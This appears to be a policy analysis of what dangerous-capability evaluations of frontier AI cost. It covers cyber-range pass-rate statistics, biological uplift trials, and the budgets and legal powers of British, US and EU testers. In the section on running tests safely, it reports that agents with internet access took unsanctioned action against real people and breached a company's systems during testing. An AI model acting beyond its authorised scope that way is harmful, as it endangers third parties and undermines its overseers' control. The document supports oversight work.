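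The same statistics apply to failures, so 12 in a row would put the pass rate below 26%. But a 26% pass rate is far too high to be reassuring when attackers can retry. Safety testers usually want to know whether a model's pass rate is above or below some low threshold, and successes are much more informative about that than failures. The next table shows how many consecutive successes or failures would settle the question with 95% confidence, and what they would cost at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per attempt.

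| Pass rate of concern | Successes in a row to show it is higher | Cost | Failures in a row to show it is lower | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $840 | 5 | $840 |
| 10% | 2 | $336 | 29 | $4,872 |
| 1% | 1 | $168 | 299 | $50,232 |

The real gap is probably wider, because failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol is on the expensive side of this table. AISI says that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even if Sol had been given 12 attempts, like the other models, and failed them all, the result would be compatible with a pass rate of up to 26%. It is much easier to show that the Astra models are better. Two failures by Sol and 12 successes by GPT-6.2 Astra would be a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

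AISI could learn more from Sol's failures if it could measure how close Sol came to succeeding. On The Last Ones, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps each model completes. Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic but leaves no fixed list of steps to count. For the same reason, a tester could not easily use Google DeepMind's milestone method, which starts agents partway along a known path. A tester could record how many of the three Windows systems an agent took over, but that is a much coarser measure.

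### A test that nobody fails

A regulator now knows that both Astra models can solve Zero Energy, but not how much harder a network they could take over. Their success rates also cannot show which model is stronger. A model with an 80% pass rate would still have a 9% chance of succeeding in 11 straight attempts.

Time and cost are still useful for comparing models after every model passes the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's and took 64% less time. These differences matter to an attacker with little money or a defender who needs time to respond. But they measure how efficiently a model solves this network, so a later model that could defeat much stronger defences might cost only slightly less on this test.

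Shorter tests have reached the same limit. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, while Sol averaged 94% and 85%. Those scores leave little room to measure improvement. A tester who relied on these cheaper challenges would have seen a small improvement from Sol to Astra, but on Zero Energy, Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed.

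One remedy is to keep replacing the tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score leaves room to measure improvement in the next model. But those flaws will not be new for long, so the tester would have to keep paying for replacements.

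Large ranges are much harder to replace. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and its later results suggest a doubling time closer to 2.9 months. Over five months of construction, that length would grow by a factor of 2.1 to 3.3, so a range just beyond models' reach at the start would be out of date by the time it was finished. A range meant to stay out of reach for a further year would have to be 12 to 58 times as long as the tasks models could manage when construction began. These figures are rough, because longer tasks are not always harder, but they help explain how AISI could design a test well beyond models' abilities and still misjudge how long it would last.

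A tester who waits for the old test to fail before building a new one may also be too late. The NCSC expects open models, which anyone can download, to reach comparable cyber skill during 2027, and KBY Technologies cites AISI's estimate that they trail the strongest models by four to six months. If a new range takes five months to build, open models could have a new capability by the time the tester can measure it.

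### Where the money goes

Most of the cost of a hard test comes from building it, rather than from running attempts. Suppose that five specialists spent five months building a range full time, at $15,000 a month each. Construction would cost $375,000, more than 50 times the cost of the 23 successful attempts. If the range distinguished between 20 models before they all began to pass, construction would add $18,750 to the cost of testing each model, compared with $125,000 if the range distinguished between only three.

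Construction costs also affect which dangers a tester looks for. A public tester with $750,000 for new tests could build two such ranges and run thousands of attempts at them for a similar sum. The tester might still have no test for an attack on a cloud system or a power station.

Human baselines are a separate expense. Thesis9 points out that people spent five months building the range, not attacking it, so that time isn't a baseline for GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour success, though some coverage compared the two. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely by how much. Timing skilled attackers on the network would help. If three experts worked for 40 hours each at $150 an hour, the baseline would cost $18,000, more than AISI's 23 successful attempts cost. Some of the experts might fail, and the tester would then know only that the task takes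 them more than 40 hours.

The experts would need to be people who had not built the range, and afterwards they would know how to solve it, which conflicts with the need for secrecy. If a solution gets into a model's training data, a later success may come from memory. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Cisco built a private benchmark because it had no better way to measure its own security models. Private tests are harder to memorise, but other researchers cannot check them for mistakes, and each organisation may pay for much the same work.

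Unpublished software flaws are expensive and useful for only a short time. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that they cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million. He would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A buyer who keeps a flaw secret to preserve the test leaves the software's users exposed, but reporting it to the software's maker soon makes it public.

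Zero Energy avoided this expense by letting the models look for a route themselves, but nobody could be sure beforehand that a route existed. If every model had failed, AISI would have had to work out whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. A planted flaw guarantees that a solution exists, which makes a failure easier to interpret.

### The cost of running a test safely

In one cyber test, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of attempts the agents took sustained action against real people. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the models came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The incident was one of several across the industry. Axios reports that OpenAI's models also breached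 the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

AISI promised three changes before it would restart the tests: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests and test environments. The NCSC helped with the work. On 1 October, about two months after the incident became public, AISI said it could resume most of its testing.

In September, while AISI's riskiest tests were still suspended, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. AISI's results from Zero Energy support that rating, but AISI did not publish them until December, so a regulator that depended on AISI's range for independent evidence would have had to wait.

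Some of the new costs recur with every test. Longer attempts, for example, cost more to supervise as well as to run. Based on median times, the 23 successful attempts on Zero Energy lasted about 650 hours in total. Paying one person $60 an hour to watch each attempt would cost $39,000, nearly six times the bill for tokens. If each person watched ten attempts at once, supervision would cost $3,900. Automated monitoring could cost even less, though somebody would need to be available to stop an agent.

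Stricter controls can also hide capabilities. An agent without internet access can't look up the documentation for an unfamiliar program, so a failure may be partly due to the restriction. The Astra models' success is more impressive because they had no such help. When weaker models such as Sol fail, the restriction is another reason to be unsure whether they lack the capability. A tester could reduce this problem by supplying an offline copy of useful documentation, though this would take more preparation.

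### Cheaper ways to build hard tests

AI may reduce the cost of building tests. Models that can build their own hacking tools can probably also configure machines, write fake company documents and produce variations on an existing network. They could also check the work by making a trial attempt, which might reveal an error such as Zero Energy's faulty router before the official test begins. An attempt costs $168, which is little compared with the cost of months of building. Human experts would still have to decide whether the network resembles a real one.

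Using AI to decide what the test should contain is harder. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, so EquiStamp would not have to buy them. But a test made only of flaws that today's models can find will probably be too easy for the next generation, and the search would need the kind of internet access that AISI has just restricted. A developer's model might also retain details of a test it helped create. AI seems most useful for routine construction and checking, with people choosing the difficult parts.

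Countries can also share the cost of testing. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and Kenya, which met in Seoul in July. The members showed each other their testing tools and completed a first guide to good practice. If all ten split the cost of a $375,000 range equally, each would pay $37,500.

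Each additional institute that holds a test could leak it. If each had a 3% chance of leaking the test in a given year, ten institutes would have a 26% chance of at least one leak. A hidden fault in the test would also affect all ten sets of results, and governments may hesitate to share details of attacks that could work on real networks.

The institutes would learn more if each one built a different range and tested models on it for the others. Each would get results from ten networks for about the price of building one, without sending its solutions abroad. A single mistake would be less likely to affect every result, and when models solved one range, nine would remain. The tests would still need similar token limits and scaffolds, or differences between the institutes' methods could be mistaken for differences between models.

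## Laboratory trials with people: the price of testing for help with biological weapons

A tester can copy a cyber range and restart an agent as often as the budget allows. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder because a model can write out a laboratory procedure, but a person has to carry it out. Testers therefore have to compare the success rates of people with the model and similar people without it. Researchers call the difference uplift.

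These trials test people who each work for days or weeks, rather than repeated attempts by an AI agent. The tester has to recruit, supervise and pay each participant, and no participant can repeat the task from scratch, because they remember what they learned the first time. Some people would succeed without the model, so the tester also needs a control group that doesn't use it. Researchers can't ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills.

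### From written tests to the laboratory

Testers usually begin with written questions. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments, cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology test, cost $2.9 million. Running a finished test on another model costs very little. A low score can help rule out a danger, but a high score does not show whether the model would help anyone in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Outside testers still use written tests, partly because they are quick. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used four of them in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, alongside tests of agents on more complex work.

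Testers also rely on expert ratings. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. But without a control group, such ratings can't show how much better a user would do with the model than with a search engine.

Planning exercises can include a control group. Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a detailed procedure for a difficult virology task, and graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors that would guarantee failure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure.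 Anthropic warns that even a perfect written procedure would be hard to carry out.

Amazon ran a much larger exercise, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In the biology part, 139 people with limited training wrote plans with a model, without one, or first without and then with it. Experts who did not know which plans involved the model found no material uplift.

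The rule for declaring uplift required an improvement to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. This rule reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. If a real effect had an 80% chance of passing each of two independent comparisons, it would pass both only 64% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues name the cost of expert graders as a limitation. The biology participants wrote 184 plans, and each plan needed at least four gradings, so there were at least 736 gradings in total. If each took two hours and graders were paid $100 an hour, 736 gradings would cost about $147,000.

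Very few studies have tested people in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a routine three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur 26% of the time.

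Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that participants vary too much for such studies to rely on statistical significance, and that researchers should focus on how AI helps. That makes sense for a pilot, but a regulator who wants to know the size of the effect needs many more participants.

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. The table compares its price and staffing with those of the other methods.

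| Evidence | Example | Price or staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Written test | Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million to build |
| Written test | LAB-Bench | $2.9 million to build |
| Expert ratings | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | More than a dozen experts |
| Planning exercise | Anthropic, virology procedure | 28 participants, 16 hours each, plus graders |
| Planning exercise | Gupta and colleagues, biology | 139 participants, four to six gradings per plan |
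| Laboratory pilot | Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 participants, about three days per attempt |
| Laboratory trial | Active Site | $1.9 million, 153 participants, eight weeks |

### The Active Site trial

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that most participants were undergraduates and that all had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off.

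Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). They received goals and equipment but no instructions. The five tasks used low-risk materials, and three of them together stood in for the main steps of building a virus. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Before the trial began, Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

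| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The largest difference, on growing cells, just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but the researchers compared four tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if AI had no effect on any task, four independent comparisons would have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result.

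People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though these results are closely related. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems likely.

The funders were Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. Active Site consulted its funders about the design but did not give them authority over it.

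The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, reports that four people worked on it for over a year. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle to more trials than money.

### What the null result excludes

To compare two success rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, a trial needs roughly

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

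The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The next table shows the cost of several designs at $12,400 per participant.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Cost of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 73 | $1.8 million |
| 5% | 15% | 138 | $3.4 million |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | $10.7 million |
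| 1% | 2% | 2,316 | $57 million |

The larger trials would probably cost less than these estimates, because METR says most of the costs are fixed. If two-thirds of Active Site's $1.9 million were fixed, the trial with 432 people per group would cost about $4.8 million.

Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group were enough to detect. The actual rates were far lower. A trial with groups of this size has only about a 20% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a significant result.

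The trial can still rule out a very large effect. Four successes in 77 put the success rate with AI between about 2% and 13%, well below the 40.4% in the plan. The result also contradicts the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

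The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed. But their forecasts imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial can't show that they overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

A repeat of the same size might be just as inconclusive. After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that the AI group's success rate would be 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. Distinguishing 11% from the 6.6% in the internet group would take about 650 people per group.

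Harder tasks might give trials more statistical power. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. If nobody in Active Site's internet group had succeeded, five successes in the AI group would have been statistically significant. But a task this hard might be too hard for both groups, and then the trial would show very little.

Trials with trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users, would face the opposite problem, because many of them might succeed without AI. If half did, detecting a rise to 60% with AI would take 385 scientists per group. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

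### How well written tests predict laboratory success

Written tests suggest much greater uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of written biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

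The two studies' ratios are not directly comparable, because accuracy on a set of problems gives credit for each correct answer, while Active Site's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks in a row. Even so, anyone who had used the written result to predict the laboratory result would have greatly overestimated the danger in mid-2025.

One explanation is that a lack of hands-on skill limits what novices can do with good advice. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that novices use AI badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and Zhang found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them.

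A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

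Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate on this task would have been 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the 2025 result applies to current models.

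Nobody yet knows how much a given rise in written scores changes laboratory success. Finding out would require both written scores and laboratory results for several generations of models. Active Site's trial provides one data point, for a mixture of models. Six such trials would cost about $11.4 million and might still be too small to measure the relationship well.

Improved written tests may narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, because tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real work. These tasks still do not test a person's manual skill, but automation could make that skill matter less. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments, though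 people still had to prepare materials and fix some faults. If such laboratories become common, written tests could better predict what a novice can achieve.

### Results that arrive after the model has changed

The Active Site results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Active Site gave participants access to two of them, GPT-5 in the last third of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. This kept the test more current but made it harder to tell which model the results apply to. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

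Stopping rules can't do much about this delay, because all the participants worked during the same eight weeks.

METR proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with written tests for each new model in between. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at Active Site's price. If each took as long to publish as the first, the latest published result would always be about models 8 to 14 months old.

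Even much smaller studies can take too long to finish before a model's release. Anthropic's planning exercises took longer than its automated tests, so it ran the exercises on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It then used the automated tests to argue that the released version had similar capabilities. That argument is reasonable for two versions of one model, but much less so for models released a year apart.

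Delay weakens a null result more than a positive one. If novices had succeeded far more often with 2025 models, regulators could reasonably expect the stronger 2026 models to help at least as much. But because the 2026 models are stronger, they could have a large effect even though testing found none in 2025.

### Whether to act on cheap evidence

One argument for precaution is that safeguards take time to build. METR estimates that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took months, so a developer that waits for a worrying trial result may have no protection ready. METR therefore recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The power calculation supports this caution, because a trial that would miss a doubling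 about four times in five gives little reason to remove a safeguard.

Others could reasonably object that cheap evidence overstates the danger. Written tests suggested a large effect that the laboratory trial did not find, and the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants in the trial also received the equipment and materials and were not asked to combine the tasks into one project, so even those who passed all three core tasks did not show that they could build a virus on their own. Hall similarly reports, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that experienced scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

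Precaution can also inconvenience ordinary users who pose little risk. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that switched many biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update cut these switches by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and education.

That example also suggests when cheap evidence is good enough. A developer that controls access to its model can start with strict safeguards and loosen them as better evidence arrives, so the harm from being too cautious is temporary. METR limits its proposal for periodic trials to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't add safeguards to the copies people already have, so a trial that finds substantial uplift eight months later comes too late to change the decision to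 release it. The case for acting on written tests and planning exercises is therefore strongest for open models.

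## Public testers in Britain, the United States and Europe: what their budgets and the law allow

Early evidence about a model is useful to a government only if someone outside the company can collect it before release. In Britain and the United States, outside testers' access before release still depends largely on the developer's consent. The European Union can demand access to models already on its market, but it has fewer specialists to test them than Britain has.

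### Three public testers

| Body | Money | Staff | What it may demand from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Nothing by law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million in the last budget; $28 million requested for 2027 | Very few | Testing is officially voluntary |
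| EU AI Office | €9 million for outside technical help, on top of its own staff | Over 140, including more than 40 on AI safety | Information and access to models, backed by fines |

AISI's basic figures come from DSIT (2025), the science department that houses it. The planned £60 million a year was meant to maintain its current operations until 2030, although the newest models cost several times more to run each year. The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

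CAISI is much smaller. A letter from U.S. House members (2026) gives its last allocation as $10 million, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Slides from NIST (2026) list a baseline of $11.0 million and propose $28.0 million for 2027. The same budget request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

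The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026 an Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the center "tiny" and found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

How many models each body can test properly depends on its budget. According to DSIT (2026), AISI has tested more than 30 models since its founding in late 2023, or about 13 a year. At that rate, spending $1 million on each model would cost $13 million a year. That is about a sixth of AISI's planned £60 million, at $1.30 to the pound, but more than CAISI's last allocation.

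Most of the EU AI Office's staff do work other than testing. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The trade publication Forkast expects new recruits to bring the office's staff to about 165. A July 2026 notice from EU Careers (2026) sought specialists to build and run tests, but they might also investigate breaches of the law.

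The office buys some of its expertise. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) describes a six-part call for contractors, with five parts covering major categories of risk, such as chemical and biological weapons. Split equally, the €9 million would give each part €1.5 million, less than the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial.

A public supercomputer such as Britain's Isambard-AI can run open models, but closed models normally run on machines that the developer controls. To test a closed model, a public body needs the developer's permission and either free access or money to pay for tokens.

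### What rests on consent

Britain's AISI is the best funded of the three testers, but it has no power to demand a model and relies on goodwill for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how that access was interrupted in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days.

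The administration's stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treats the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. But Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had also declined to submit a model earlier, and counts two refusals within a month.

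AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model on a similar schedule could have gone from final testing to public release during the seventeen-day hold without AISI seeing it.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to close this gap. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or ensure action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it lists in British law include the lack of legal powers over access and the lack of independent checks on safety claims.

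A new power would have limits because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, but a developer could then delay its British release, and AISI would not see the model until customers elsewhere already had it. Late access would still be better than none, but it would not replace developers' cooperation.

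The US government has used strong pressure alongside voluntary rules. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that a June executive order created a framework for vetting models for up to 30 days before release, with participation described as voluntary. The same month, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

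A developer that has watched this happen may not feel free to refuse a test. But such pressure does not give CAISI a dependable right to a certain number of days, a certain version of the model or enough tokens. Neither does the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and several developers released in October. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the commitment as a welcome but voluntary step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

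The European Union has the clearest powers. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, request information, require changes and impose sanctions. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can demand access to a model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

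The Commission could begin using these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Forkast reports that the AI Office has sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and interprets the requests as gathering evidence before imposing penalties. They are also a cheap way to start, because developers have to produce the documents while the office decides where to spend its own testing money.

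The Act mostly governs models that developers have placed on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. The power to demand access therefore does little to ensure that models are tested before release, and the EU relies on developers to do that testing themselves.

### What the law asks of outside testers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with up-to-date methods. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for each serious risk, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early for a qualified tester and failed to find one.

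The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests. It says evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated attempts, along with versions of the model with few safeguards. After release, signatories should give some independent evaluators access free of charge.

Those provisions address most of the ways a tester with a small budget can miss a capability, but they set no number for "enough". A tester could make five attempts at each task and call that enough, although five failures would not rule out a 45% pass rate. A stricter code could require signatories to state the detection limit for each dangerous task and let them decide how to reach it.

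American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their reports on new models must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Neither state requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), how California applies its law could still influence other governments.

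Illinois goes further. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

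But according to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports on whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, and makes recommendations. If a framework promises ten attempts at a cyber range, an auditor can confirm that the company made ten attempts and recorded them honestly, but the detection limit is still 26%. The auditor might recommend more attempts, but the law does not make the audit a new test of the model.

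Who pays for testing depends on the system. Taxpayers fund AISI, CAISI and the AI Office's own evaluations. Under the EU Code, the developer appoints the outside testers and would normally pay them. California and New York leave testing and its cost to the developer. In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor.

### When access runs out before the money

The shared connections, usage caps and short deadlines that outside testers describe can waste a generous budget. The number of attempts a tester can complete is the smallest of three figures:

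- what the budget allows: B / c
- what the usage cap allows: R × D / T
- what the clock allows: N × (D / h), with D / h rounded down

Here B is the budget and c is the cost of an attempt. The tester may use R tokens a day for D days, and each attempt needs T tokens. Up to N attempts can run at the same time, and each takes h days.

On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt cost $168, used 73.1 million tokens and lasted 15.4 hours. Suppose a tester has $100,000, five days of access, ten copies of the network and a cap of 500,000 tokens a minute. The money would pay for 595 attempts, and five days on ten copies would be long enough for 70, but the token cap would allow only 49. The tester would leave more than $90,000 unspent, and the detection limit would be 6% instead of the 0.5% possible with 595 attempts.

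Under the same cap, a test lasting the EU Code's 20 business days (four calendar weeks) would allow 275 attempts and cost $46,200, and the detection limit would fall to 1.1%. Doubling the tester's budget in this example would not add any attempts, but doubling the cap would raise the number to 430, the most that can be made in four weeks.

A developer can therefore weaken a test just by giving the tester a slow connection, without refusing the test or influencing the tester. The reason may be innocent, such as a shortage of computing power just before a launch. Testers should report how many days they had, the cap and how many attempts they had planned, so that a regulator can see which limit ended the test.

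### Who pays the tester

Whoever pays for a test may also influence it. Each arrangement has a different weakness, and most have a partial remedy.

| Way of paying | Source of bias | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Politicians may favour national companies or want to avoid bad news | Budgets set for several years and a duty to publish results |
| Fees collected by a regulator | The regulator may come to depend on the companies' income | A formula set in law, with the same fee whatever the test finds |
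| Developer hires the tester | A tester may want to be hired again | Someone else assigns the tester |
| Free credits | The developer can stop giving them | A fixed pledge to a shared pool before testing starts |
| Developer tests and outsiders check | The developer picks the tasks and settings | Outsiders add tasks and rerun a random sample of attempts |
| Shared results | One tester's mistake spreads to everyone | Each institute repeats some of the others' attempts |

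Publicly funded testers avoid commercial conflicts of interest but can still face political ones. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Closer ties could help a small body get cooperation from other agencies, but they also make it harder for outsiders to trust a reassuring result about a company the administration supports, especially when the centre does not publish its work.

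Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will mainly use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive up to £200 million in free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than three times AISI's planned annual funding. Credits cost a developer less than their list price and let researchers do work they could not otherwise afford. But when a tester uses credits, the company that provides them may be able to see how they are used, and could decline to renew them after an unwelcome report.

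An Illinois law is meant to limit the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own auditor. The software distributor Carahsoft summarises the law as barring auditors with a financial interest in the developer and requiring a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. An auditor who owns no shares in a company may still want to be hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned the evaluators, a company could not reward a lenient one with more work.

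Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify testing firms that meet requirements AISI helped to write. They warn against overloading AISI's technical staff. Certification would increase the number of competent testers, but it would not give them access to models.

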